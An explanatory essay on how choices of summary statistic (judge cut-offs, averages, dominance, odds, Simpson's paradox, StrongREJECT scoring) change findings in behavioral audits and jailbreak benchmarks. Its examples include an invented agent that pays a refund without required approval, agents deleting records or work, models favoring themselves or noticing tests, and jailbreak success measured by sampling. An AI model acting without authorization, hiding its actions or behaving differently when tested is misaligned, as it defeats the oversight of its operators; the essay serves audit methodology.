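# How the choice of summary statistic shapes conclusions in behavioral audits of generative models

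## What does an auditor discard when a long output becomes one number?

A behavioral audit judges a generative model (a system that produces text, images or actions in response to an input) by its outputs on chosen inputs, without examining its internal workings. Auditors use this approach to find out how often a chatbot declines requests, whether it flatters its users, or whether an AI agent (a model that uses software tools over many steps) follows its operator's rules. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such methods as fast, inexpensive and scalable because they need only a model's outputs and some reference answers. Questions of conduct rarely have reference answers, so the auditor instead uses a judge, which can be a person, a rule or another language model that labels or scores each output.

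Readers of an audit mostly see a summary statistic, a single number to which the auditor reduces a set of outputs, such as a refusal rate or an average judge score. Two auditors with identical outputs can publish different findings because one reports a count and the other an average. The practical question is which findings depend on that choice.

Auditors have to reduce long outputs to something simpler, partly because there can be too much to read. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million transcripts (records of what a model read, wrote and did) for cases in which a model had reached the internet. A first scan looked for traces such as web addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about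 and nothing else of similar or worse severity. Even in a small audit, long outputs are hard to compare directly because they do not line up. Two agents given the same task may have no step in common after the third, so an auditor has to place both on a common scale to say that one behaved worse than the other.

Scores can also help researchers choose which transcripts to read. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic has used to check every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior, an "auditor" model simulates scenarios and a judge model scores the transcripts. Anthropic explained that the judge scores several dimensions so that researchers can quickly search and filter for the most interesting transcripts. A rough score is good enough for this purpose, but people rely on it much more when it appears in a table and the transcripts go unread.

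### One transcript through five reductions

In an invented case, a travel agency lets an AI agent handle refunds but requires a manager's approval for refunds above $200. A customer asks for $340 back on a double booking. Over forty steps, the agent finds both bookings, reads the rules, notes in its reasoning that the manager is away until Monday, pays out the $340, and leaves the manager a message explaining what it did and why. An auditor wants to know how often agents act without authorization.

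*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's log into inputs (the instructions, constraints and tools), execution (the loop of reasoning, tool calls and responses from the environment) and outputs (the final submission and its grading). The auditor starts with all three.

A judge reads the transcript and gives it a 7 on a scale from 1 to 10 for unauthorized action. The score omits the amount, the manager's absence and the candid message. Another agent that overpaid by $10 and then deleted the record might also get a 7, though most managers would treat the two agents very differently.

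**From score to yes or no.** The auditor now sets a cut-off, the score at which an output starts to count as a case. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that generates test scenarios for a behavior the researcher chooses. In their own experiments, they count a transcript as a case if it scores at least 7 out of 10. At that cut-off the refund is a case. The auditor keeps only whether the score reached 7, and discards the difference between a 7 and a 10 or between a 1 and a 6. Many agent benchmarks assign a yes or no directly, without first giving a score. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that receive the same fail, one for a minor syntax error and the other for deleting an entire Git branch (a line of saved work in a code repository).

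Because models vary between runs, the auditor repeats the refund task five times and gets scores of 7, 2, 3, 6 and 2. The task counts as a yes if one case in five attempts is enough, but as a no if the majority decides. Averaging the scores before applying the cut-off gives 4, which is also a no, so the order of the reductions matters too. A yes under the "at least once" rule omits how often the behavior occurred, and a no under the majority rule omits that it occurred at all. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) includes the attempt budget and stopping rule among six things a safety test must specify before its score can be interpreted, since these determine whether the number means success per attempt, success over all attempts or time to the first success. The choice matters most for borderline tasks. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, scores varied a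 good deal between runs in scenarios with middling averages, but hardly changed in those with very high or very low averages.

**From many tasks to one average.** Suppose the auditor finds unauthorized action in 20% of runs across 100 tasks. One agent could produce that figure by breaking the rules every time on the same 20 tasks, perhaps the ones where the manager is away, and never on the other 80. Another could produce it by breaking them one time in five on every task. The agency can take those 20 tasks away from the first agent, but the second has no particular set of tasks to remove. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of average success rates in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and propose a separate measure of consistency. For each task *t*, they take the share of successful runs, *p*ₜ, compute (2*p*ₜ − 1)², and average the results over tasks. If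 success in the refund audit means keeping to the rules, the first agent has a consistency of 1 and the second has a consistency of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

Averaging changes loses information in a similar way. If a new version of the agent behaves worse on ten tasks and better on ten others, the average change can be zero. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes how to average only the tasks that worsened most, such as the worst tenth, alongside the overall change. The paper also points out more generally that a total may be enough to answer the developer's question but not the question of whoever deploys the system.

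**From many averages to one overall score.** The auditor has also measured deception (4%) and flattery (30%), and publishes the mean of the three rates, 18%. A rival agent with 4% unauthorized action, 20% deception and 30% flattery also gets 18%, although it deceives five times as often. Weighting the rates equally is a judgment about how much each behavior matters, but the mean doesn't show that judgment. In the system card (a developer's published report on a model) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called the model "a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior" in its automated behavioral audit. Readers can't tell from that phrase which behaviors got worse, or whether some improved. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still average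 well.

### What people conclude from the numbers

Auditors draw at least five kinds of conclusion from summary statistics, and the kinds do not need the same evidence.

| Kind | What it asserts | Example from the refund audit |
|---|---|---|
| Existence claim | The model shows the behavior at least sometimes | The agent has paid a refund without the required approval |
| Level | How often | It acts without authorization in 20% of runs |
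| Ranking | Which model does it more | It does so more often than a rival agent |
| Effect | What a change did | A reminder of the rule lowers the rate by 12 percentage points |
| Trend | How the behavior moves over time or scale | The rate has fallen with each new release |

One checked transcript is enough to show that a behavior exists. Kirgis and colleagues therefore set a light burden of proof for safety monitoring, where a few confirmed incidents may be all an evaluator needs. Estimating how often a behavior occurs requires much more, because the estimate also depends on how the auditor picked the inputs. Ulurmak and Kurban note that open-ended red teaming, in which testers hunt for failures and adapt as they find them, is good for discovery but gives no estimate of prevalence without a model of how the cases were sampled. Gupta and colleagues recommend one Anthropic tool, Petri, for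 finding out which behaviors exist and another, Bloom, for measuring how common a known behavior is.

Bloom also shows that evidence for a ranking can be sound even when the rates themselves are uncertain. Gupta and colleagues note that the true prevalence of a behavior in a model is generally unknown, so they couldn't check Bloom's rates against it. Instead, they gave models hidden instructions to adopt ten different quirks and compared each with the same model without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two for nine quirks. On the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. This is decent evidence that a higher Bloom rate means more of the behavior, but it doesn't establish that a model with a rate of 20% in Bloom's scenarios would have the same rate elsewhere.

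A rate can also fall for more than one reason. Gupta and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 favored itself when choosing between options that included itself, and found that more reasoning could reduce this bias. The rate fell because the model increasingly recognized the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because its choices became more even-handed. Someone who wants an impartial evaluator would interpret that drop differently from someone who only wants to avoid self-dealing.

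### Units and measures of agreement

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or higher for awareness of being tested, compared with 36% of Claude Opus 5.5's. The scoring draws on readings of the model's internal states as well as its outputs. Subtracting one percentage from the other gives a difference of 7 percentage points. Because 7 is 19% of 36, this is also a relative increase of 19%, and a careless reader can easily confuse the two figures.

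A confidence interval shows how far off an estimate might be because the auditor saw only a sample. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. For a rate *p* from *n* independent outputs, an approximate interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so 20 cases in 100 give a range from about 12% to 28%. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened thirteen models, each with a documented hidden tendency that certain prompts should trigger, against two conditions fixed in advance. A model had to show its tendency on more than 50% of trigger prompts and exceed an ordinary control model by a margin whose 95% interval lay entirely above 20 percentage points. The paper computed the interval by bootstrap, which means redrawing the data at random many times and measuring how much the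 result varies. Seven models passed. A model at 60% against a control at 35% would fail if the interval for the 25-point difference ran from 14 to 36 points.

Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two judges each label 10 of 100 transcripts as harmful, and 5 of their choices are the same. They agree on 90 transcripts, the 5 that both call harmful and the 85 that both call harmless. But two judges who each picked 10 transcripts at random would agree on about 82, because both would label most transcripts harmless. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1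 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each judge had called half the transcripts harmful, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

Rank correlations are the usual way to compare two orderings. Kendall's tau is the number of model pairs that both orderings rank the same way, minus the number they rank differently, divided by the total number of pairs. If one statistic orders four models A, B, C, D and another orders them A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs match, and tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Spearman's rho, which is based on the difference between each model's two ranks, is 0.80 for the same orderings. Both range from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical orders. Neither shows where the orderings disagree. Comparing A, B, C, D with B, A, C, D also gives 0.67 and 0.80, although the top-ranked model is different.

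Rank correlations also ignore how high the scores are. Gupta and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.86 between the scores of their best judge model, Claude Opus 4.1, and human scores on 40 transcripts. A judge that scored every transcript two points higher than humans did would have a correlation of 1, but it would put many more transcripts above a cut-off of 7. Gupta and colleagues therefore also checked agreement at the two ends of the scale, where it was strongest.

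### Noise, and what more data cannot fix

Sampling noise is the part of a result that depends on which tasks and runs happened to be sampled. If a judge gives model B a 9 on 30% of its transcripts and a 1 on the rest, an auditor would estimate the rate of high scores to within about 9 percentage points from 100 transcripts, and to within about 0.9 points from 10,000.

Model A, by comparison, gets a 5 on every transcript. A looks worse on the average score, which is 5.0 for A and 3.4 for B, but B looks worse on the rate at a cut-off of 7, which is 0% for A and 30% for B. A million more transcripts would not resolve this contradiction, because it comes from the choice of statistic. Whether that choice can reverse a given comparison depends on the shapes of the two score distributions.

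When summary statistics disagree on real data, the cause is usually a mix of noise and a real difference in what they measure. *The FID Lottery* (2026) examines 25 training runs of one image generator that differed only in their random seed. Researchers generated images from each run with ten further seeds and scored them with FID, a common measure of image quality on which lower is better. They then ranked the runs by the mean, minimum and maximum of their ten scores. The three rankings disagreed even though they came from the same 250 scores, and the run with the best minimum was not the run with the best mean. Changing the network that extracts features from the images mattered far less. Under each of the three summaries, the rankings from two such networks had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.94. Some of the disagreement between the summaries is probably noise, since the best of ten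 scores is itself an imprecise estimate. More batches of ten would make each ranking more stable, but the rankings could still differ because the same run need not have the best mean, minimum and maximum.

Error bars in audits generally cover only random variation. Gupta and colleagues generated three sets of 100 transcripts for each model and behavior and reported that the rate mostly varied little between sets. A reader can use that variation to estimate the rate in a fourth set, given the same judge and the same cut-off of 7. They also had judge models score the same transcripts five times, and Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score. But a judge that consistent can still disagree with every other judge, and the rate at a cut-off of 5 could be very different even if the rate at 7 were the same in every set.

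## When must two statistics agree, and when can they reverse each other?

For each model, an auditor can plot the share of outputs that score at or above each possible cut-off on the judge's scale. The curve starts at 100% and never rises as the cut-off increases. If one model's curve is never below the other's and is above it somewhere, the first model's scores have *first-order stochastic dominance* over the second's, which on a scale of harm makes the first model the worse one.

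If model A's scores dominate model B's, A's average is at least as high as B's under every non-decreasing scoring. Such a scoring gives each judge score a value and never gives a higher score a lower value. Examples are the raw score, its square, and a yes or no at a cut-off of 7. Two such scorings can differ over whether the models tie, but they can't rank the models in opposite orders.

The proof is short. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10, let *S*(*c*) be the share of a model's outputs that score *c* or more, and let *g* be the scoring. An output with score *x* gets *g*(0) plus every step *g*(*c*) − *g*(*c* − 1) up to *x*. Averaging over outputs gives

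average of *g* = *g*(0) + the sum over *c* from 1 to 10 of [*g*(*c*) − *g*(*c* − 1)] × *S*(*c*).

Because *g* is non-decreasing, no step is negative. So if A's *S*(*c*) is at least as large as B's at every *c*, each term in A's sum is at least as large as the matching term in B's, and A's total is at least as large as B's. If the curves cross, A has the larger share at one cut-off and B at another. The rates at those two cut-offs are both averages of non-decreasing scorings, and they rank the models in opposite orders.

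Medians and other percentiles also respect dominance, since an auditor can read them off the same curve. Some statistics don't, such as the consistency measure of Rabanser and colleagues, which gives the same top score to an agent that always breaks the rules and one that never does. The guarantee also requires that both models be scored the same way, so it fails if a judge makes more mistakes on one model's outputs than on the other's.

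### When the curves cross

Suppose a judge scores ten outputs from each of two models for harm. Model A gets ten 4s. Model B gets eight 1s and two 10s.

| Statistic | Model A | Model B | Looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 4.0 | 2.8 | A |
| Rate at cut-off 3 | 100% | 20% | A |
| Rate at cut-off 7 | 0% | 20% | B |
| Mean of squared scores | 16.0 | 20.8 | B |

With raw scores, every step in the formula equals 1, so the mean is the sum of the rates at all ten cut-offs. A's rate is 80 percentage points higher at cut-offs 2, 3 and 4, which adds 2.4 points to its mean relative to B's. B's rate is 20 percentage points higher at each cut-off from 5 to 10, which offsets 1.2 of those points and leaves A 1.2 points worse. The mean is a reasonable summary if each extra point on the scale is equally bad. But if a 10 is a working recipe for a nerve agent and a 4 is a rude joke, few people would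 accept that A's higher rates at the low cut-offs outweigh B's at the high ones.

An auditor who can rule out some scorings can sometimes rank two models even when their curves cross. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) argues that first-order comparisons don't capture behavior in the tail, where toxic or unsafe outputs lie, and uses second-order dominance instead. On a harm scale, the corresponding restriction is that each additional point must count at least as much as the one before. The auditor then compares the average amount by which outputs exceed each cut-off, counting outputs below it as zero. Suppose a model C gets eight 3s and two 10s. Its curve crosses A's, because all of A's outputs reach 4 and only a fifth of C's do. But C's average excess is larger at every cut-off (4.4 against 4.0 above zero, 1.4 against 1.0 above 3, 1.2 against 0 above 4), so C is worse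 under every scoring that meets the restriction. The restriction doesn't settle A against B, because the raw score and its square both meet it but rank the two models differently.

Reversals in real data can be slight. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, compared AI systems that grade drawings of clock faces, a common screening test for cognitive impairment, on a scale from 0 to 5. Over 597 drawings, the best vision model trained for the task was off by 0.52 points on average, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5 was off by 0.67. Yet GPT-5 came within one point of the human grade on 92% of drawings, and the trained model on 91%. GPT-5 made more small errors and perhaps slightly fewer large ones. The confidence intervals for 91% and 92% overlap, so this reversal may be noise.

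Sampling noise can also hide a crossing. An auditor who sees no score of 9 or 10 in 100 independent outputs can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3%. So one model may dominate another in the sample and still produce rare, severe outputs more often. Repeated attempts can also reverse a ranking, because a model that fails occasionally on every task and one that always fails on a few tasks can swap places as the number of attempts grows.

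### Averaging ratings with unequal steps

Judge scores are usually ordinal. A 7 is worse than a 6, but the step from 6 to 7 need not equal the step from 1 to 2. The mean treats all steps as equal. In the example above, B would have the higher mean if the auditor counted each 10 as more than 16 and left the other scores unchanged. An ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer 10 to 17, because both keep the scores in the same order.

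Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing Ordinal Data with Metric Models*, showed that treating ordinal ratings as measured quantities can produce false alarms, missed effects and even reversed differences. A reversal can happen when two groups differ in spread. Suppose one model's outputs all have a severity of 7, while half of another's have a severity of 2 and half have 14. The second model is worse on average, at 8 against 7. A judge whose scale stops at 10 records the 14s as 10s, so the second model's average falls to 6 and the ranking reverses. Capping the scale never gives a more severe output a lower score, so it can reverse the ranking only if the two models' cumulative distributions of true severity cross, as they do here.

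An auditor can instead estimate the size of the steps. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies Rasch measurement theory, a family of models from educational testing, to ratings by language models. The basic Rasch model starts from the log-odds that a rater chooses one category over the category just below it. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and log-odds are their logarithm.) It sets these log-odds equal to the measure of whatever is being rated, minus the difficulty of the item, the severity of the rater and a threshold for that category. Because each category has its own threshold, the steps need not be equal. Because severity is a separate term, an auditor can also check whether a judge became stricter when the questions came in reverse order. To accept the resulting ranking, a reader has to accept the Rasch model's assumptions about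 how ratings arise. An auditor doesn't need those assumptions if one audited model dominates the other, because dominance is enough to show which is worse.

### Which model changed more

Even with dominance, two statistics can disagree about the size of a change. Suppose a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) raises one model's harm rate from 2% to 10% and another's from 40% to 50%. The second model's rise is larger in percentage points (10 against 8), but the first model's is larger in odds, which are multiplied by 5.4 against 1.5. Both measures show that both models got worse, but they differ on which was more affected.

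A simple test shows when such a disagreement is possible for rises in a rate. One rise is at least as large as another on every scale that keeps rates in order, such as log-odds, exactly when its range contains the other's. A rise from 10% to 50% is therefore at least as large as a rise from 20% to 40% on any such scale. If part of the second range lies outside the first, a scale that stretches only that part enough will make the second rise larger. The ranges 2–10% and 40–50% don't overlap, so either rise can be larger, depending on the scale.

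An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another, as when a prompt affects one model more than the other. Loftus (1978) pointed out in *On Interpretation of Interactions* that a change of scale can remove many interactions. For example, if memory scores fall by different amounts in two groups, the groups may still have lost the same amount of memory, because test scores need not be proportional to what people remember. But if a prompt makes one model worse and the other better, which is called a crossover interaction, no order-preserving change of scale can make the two effects equal.

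*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) compared two accuracy gains in percentage points, in log-odds and as the fraction of remaining errors removed. Accuracy rose from 17% to 62% on the easy tier of a benchmark, but only from 57% to 66% on real duplicates. The benchmark gain was larger on all three scales for each of eight random seeds. The share of the benchmark gain that failed to carry over to real data was less stable, at 78.5% in points, 80.3% in log-odds and 60.0% as error reduction. The range test doesn't guarantee even the direction, because the second range extends four points beyond the first, but a scale could reverse it only by giving those four points more weight than the 40 points between 17% and 57%. It seems fair to treat the direction as reliable and the 78.5% as dependent on the scale.

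When a judge gives scores instead of a yes or no, one model's average rises by at least as much as another's under every non-decreasing scoring exactly when its share of outputs at or above every cut-off rises by at least as much. The earlier proof still works with changes in *S*(*c*) in place of *S*(*c*). Suppose all of model A's outputs move from 2 to 5 and all of model B's move from 6 to 8. Neither model improves on any statistic in the family. A's mean rises more, by 3 points against 2, but at a cut-off of 7, A's rate stays at 0% while B's rises from 0% to 100%.

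Economists reached a closely related result for difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in a treated group. The method relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that without the treatment both groups would have changed by the same average amount. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, proved that this assumption holds under every strictly increasing rescaling of the outcome if and only if the groups' distributions would also have changed in parallel at every point. This condition is met if treatment is randomly assigned, if the distribution would have stayed the same without treatment, or if the population mixes these two cases. It is hard to meet otherwise. For example, it can't hold if the four untreated outcomes (two groups, before and after) follow bell curves with four different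 means.

An auditor of language models is often in a better position than an economist, because the auditor can run the same inputs with and without the new prompt to see whether it changed the scores. Determining which of two models the prompt affected more still requires choosing a scale.

A yes-or-no label is a special case because replacing 0 and 1 with two other numbers only stretches or shifts every average. Roth and Sant'Anna therefore note that parallel trends can't depend on which numbers are used. Converting the finished rates into odds can still change which effect is larger. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, review the competing versions of difference-in-differences for outcomes with a limited range. For outcomes that cannot be negative, such as counts, they recommend a Poisson model, which works with proportional changes.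 For ordinal outcomes, Yamauchi (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, objects that the difference between two ratings isn't well defined. Yamauchi proposes an estimator designed for such data, as do Hole and Ratcliffe (2025) in *Difference-in-differences with ordinal data*.

None of this gives auditors a default scale. Percentage points make sense for an auditor who wants to know how many more harmful outputs users will see per hundred requests. Odds make more sense for one who thinks the prompt has a similar underlying effect on every model, but changes the percentage less in models already near 0% or 100%.

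### Interactions created by the ends of a scale

Bounded scales are a common source of removable interactions. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026), which concerns how people judge whether a cue and an outcome are related, explains the mechanism. A latent judgment *J* is a sum of influences, and the reported rating is 100 × σ(*J*), where σ(*J*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*J*)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At *J* = −3, the rating is 4.7. Either of two influences adds 1 to *J* and raises the rating to 11.9, a gain of 7.2. Both together raise it to 26.9, about 8 points more than the two separate gains would predict. The influences seem to reinforce each other, although their effects on *J* only add. If *J* starts at 1, the ratings with neither, one and both influences are 73.1, 88.1 and 95.3, and the influences seem to weaken each other by about 8 points.

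The bounded-scale account is testable because it predicts the sign of the interaction from where the ratings fall on the scale. The paper applies it to one set of published ratings and concludes that it does not predict the interaction found there. An auditor therefore has to check whether a bounded scale explains a given interaction.

One check for ceiling effects is to refit the data with a model that treats a rating at either end of the scale as "this much or more" (or less). *The As-If Machine* (2026) did this with a Tobit model for human participants who had seen personalized AI scenarios about policy risks. In its second study, the scenarios raised the share of people at the top of the scale by 7.0 to 11.2 percentage points on all seven attitude questions, and the refitted effects were larger than the original ones. In the first study, hardly anyone gave the top rating on the main question,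 which was about the budget of the US National Institutes of Health, and refitting only moved the estimate from 0.12 to 0.13, so the ceiling does not explain that study's smaller effects.

Another check is to look for the effect away from the ends of the scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined how a prior score affects a judge model's own scores and found downward shifts. The shifts seemed larger near the top of the five-point scale, where scores have more room to fall than to rise. But among cases away from the ceiling, the average shift was still −0.227 points (95% interval −0.343 to −0.098), so the ceiling may have inflated the effect but didn't cause it.

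Judges can also avoid the ends of a scale when nothing external limits their scores. Zhang and colleagues found that language models grading clock drawings tended to give a 1 where humans gave a 0, and a 4 where humans gave a 5. Showing GPT-5 thirty graded examples that covered the full scale did not fix this. Such a judge may still rank models correctly while understating the differences between models near either end of the scale.

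Something similar happened in *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots reinforce parasocial behavior (here, one-sided attachment to the chatbot). Its tests, fixed before the data came in, compare scores in treatment conversations with scores in matched controls. A second judge almost never gave a 0, so it scored as neutral many responses that the first judge had credited with maintaining a boundary. The average control score rose from 0.289 to 1.207. The models' ranking barely changed (rank correlation 0.98), but the treatment effect changed sign in 7 of 24 comparisons. Both Claude models, which had the lowest control scores under the first judge, showed negative effects on all three dimensions under the second.

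The paper attributes the pattern to this floor effect. The effect plausibly explains the shrinkage, but merging the lowest scores can't by itself reverse a difference if one set of scores dominates the other. Where the sign changed, either the treatment and control curves crossed under the first judge, or the second judge also ordered some responses differently. The paper maintains its ordering of the models and treats the effect sizes as specific to the first judge, which is sensible in either case.

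Rounding can create interactions in the middle of a scale too. If a model's underlying answer is 2.4 and each of two identity attributes adds 0.3, the rounded answer is 2 with neither attribute and 3 with one or both. The second attribute seems to do nothing once the first is present. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *LLM GerryMandering* while testing methods for detecting intersectional bias, meaning treatment of people with several identities that their separate identities would not predict. They built 150 datasets of 738 subgroups each, with no true interactions. On unrounded answers, their own method flagged an average of 0.09 subgroups per dataset. Rounding to a questionnaire scale raised every method's error rate. Their method was designed to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of datasets but did so in 20% after rounding, and each published alternative they ran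 did so in at least 73%.

Rahul and colleagues mainly criticize how audits decide which subgroups to flag. Many audits flag a subgroup when a model treats it worse than groups defined by each of its attributes alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. A Muslim woman with both shifts is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference, farther than either group, though the two effects have only added. Rahul and colleagues instead measure the distance from the sum of the separate effects. Across 13 open models rating synthetic Indian personas, the usual criterion flagged about 52 subgroups per model and theirs flagged about 22, with only about nine in common. A much more stable finding was that gender identity and sexual orientation had the largest interaction of any pair in every model. This interaction reappeared when the researchers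 changed only those attributes within the same persona, but the direction of the interactions still depended on how they worded the prompt.

### Averages over different items

A comparison can also reverse when the scoring stays the same but the mix of items differs between models. Suppose an auditor sends each of two models 100 requests, some mild and some severe, and counts the harmful answers.

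| | Mild requests | Severe requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 of 80 (10%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 18% |
| Model B | 1 of 20 (5%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 33% |

A is worse than B on both mild and severe requests, yet it looks much better overall. This reversal, called *Simpson's paradox*, arises here because A received mostly mild requests and B mostly severe ones. With half of each kind, A's rate would be 30% and B's 22.5%. The mix of requests can easily differ between models when a tester adapts to each model's replies, or when an auditor drops failed runs and one model's runs fail more often on severe requests.

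The remedy follows from the same reasoning as the dominance proof. An overall rate is a weighted average of the rates for each kind of item. If A's rate is higher for every kind, its overall rate is also higher under any set of weights applied to both models. If each model is worse on a different kind, the order of the overall rates depends on the weights. Suppose A has rates of 10% on mild requests and 50% on severe ones, while another model has rates of 20% and 30%. The other model looks worse than A when 80% of requests are mild (22% against 18%) and better when 80% are severe (28% against 42%). Both models face the same requests in each case, so there is no paradox to remove, and the auditor has to say which mix of requests matters.

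An unequal mix can produce a false effect as well as a false ranking. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a study of demographic bias in language models' decisions, the wording of the instructions appeared to change how applicants' race affected hiring ratings, but the racial groups had different mixes of applications under different wordings. When the researchers compared only shared applications, this interaction shrank to −0.01 and −0.02 rating points in the two comparisons, with intervals that included zero. They then reassigned the applications so that each appeared equally often with every group, and the interaction was +0.01 and −0.01 points.

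## Does a refusal rate show how much harmful help a model gives?

A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may still give no help with it. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a model that cheerfully agrees to an illegal request and then only splits the question into pieces. (A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to answer a request it would normally decline.) Many jailbreak studies would count that response as a success for the attacker, because they don't distinguish between how often a model declines, how often it answers in some form, and how often its answer would help someone do harm.

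A model can fail to refuse far more often than it complies. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had judge models sort 900 responses to jailbroken requests into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The reference judge found that the target model did not refuse in 52.0% of cases but complied in only 16.9%. The non-refusal rate also depended on how refusals were defined. Some responses answered the opposite of the request, for example by explaining how to protect card data when asked how to steal it. Under a second judge, labeling these responses as evasions instead of refusals raised the non-refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points. With two further labeling decisions, the rate rose from 42.3% to 58.7%, while compliance hardly changed (21.8% to 22.0%). Bin Safi recommends publishing both rates.

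### Keyword matching and the StrongREJECT score

The simplest way to count refusals is keyword matching, in which a program searches each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't" and records a refusal if it finds one. This method miscounts when a model declines in words that aren't on the list, or apologizes and then helps. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of safety refusals, reports 37.4% agreement between keyword matching and human annotators, against more than 80% for most judge models trained on human labels. Jailbreak research also often counts a response with no refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak, whatever the response contains.

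Souly and colleagues designed the StrongREJECT score to fix this. A judge model decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0. A non-refusal with ratings of 3 and 4 scores (0.5 + 0.75)/2, or 0.625, and one with the lowest rating on both counts scores 0, the same as a refusal.

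To test StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses for how fully the model had been jailbroken. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored responses an average of 0.48 higher than the human raters did, and StrongREJECT scored them 0.01 higher. Keyword matching also ranked the jailbreaks badly. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a Spearman correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

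A method that was only noisy would produce a correlation near zero, so a negative correlation needs some explanation. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks good at preventing refusals tend to make the model worse at answering. They tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests anyway, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that safety-trained models refused least often tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin. These jailbreaks also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on ordinary exam questions.

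A rubric's accuracy depends on the model that applies it. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), a small judge model using this kind of rubric marked about 30% of word-for-word refusals as not refused, and the paper does not treat the resulting figures as attack success rates.

### Eight jailbreaks under three scoring procedures

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight jailbreak methods against three open models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. They scored the results by keyword matching, by a classifier that other researchers had trained on human preferences between answers, and by a rubric that the model Qwen3-30B applied using the StrongREJECT instructions. A rubric score above 0.5 counted as a success. The table gives attack success rates for each method across all three models and for each model across all eight methods.

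| | Keyword | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top method by keyword | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Top method by rubric | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight methods | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 86.8% | 27.5% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5% | 17.8% | 23.3% |
| Llama 2-7B | 44.8% | 14.8% | 10.0% |

Keyword scoring ranked one method first, but the rubric ranked it last. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's responses to that method and found that 31 only restated the request, with no refusal phrase and no answer. Across all eight methods, the keyword and rubric rankings have a Spearman correlation of about −0.46, close to what Souly and colleagues found with human ratings. The classifier's results don't always fall between the other two. It counted no successes for one method in 150 cases where the rubric counted 56, so the three procedures must differ in more than strictness.

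The ranking of the models was much more stable, with all three procedures placing Vicuna first, Qwen3 second and Llama 2 third. This was a fairly easy test, with only three models and mostly wide gaps between them, but it suggests that a crude measure can identify the weakest model even if it is useless for choosing the strongest attack.

Rankings of attacks can also change even when the scoring stays the same. On Vicuna, one method scored 64% under the rubric and another 32% when the first could draw up to 25 responses per request and the second only one. With both limited to five responses, the first scored 16% and the second 66%. The new limit also cut the first method from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

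Nguyen and colleagues then dropped the jailbreaks and sent Llama 2 the 50 original requests. The model had refused all of them when asked once, but when asked each one 100 times at ordinary sampling settings, it gave every request at least one response without a refusal phrase. The classifier counted 80% of the requests as successes and the rubric counted 50%, while one of the researchers, reading the responses informally, counted about 42%. Some responses were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request. Llama 2 does seem to give harmful answers sometimes without any jailbreak, but for perhaps half as many requests as keyword matching suggests.

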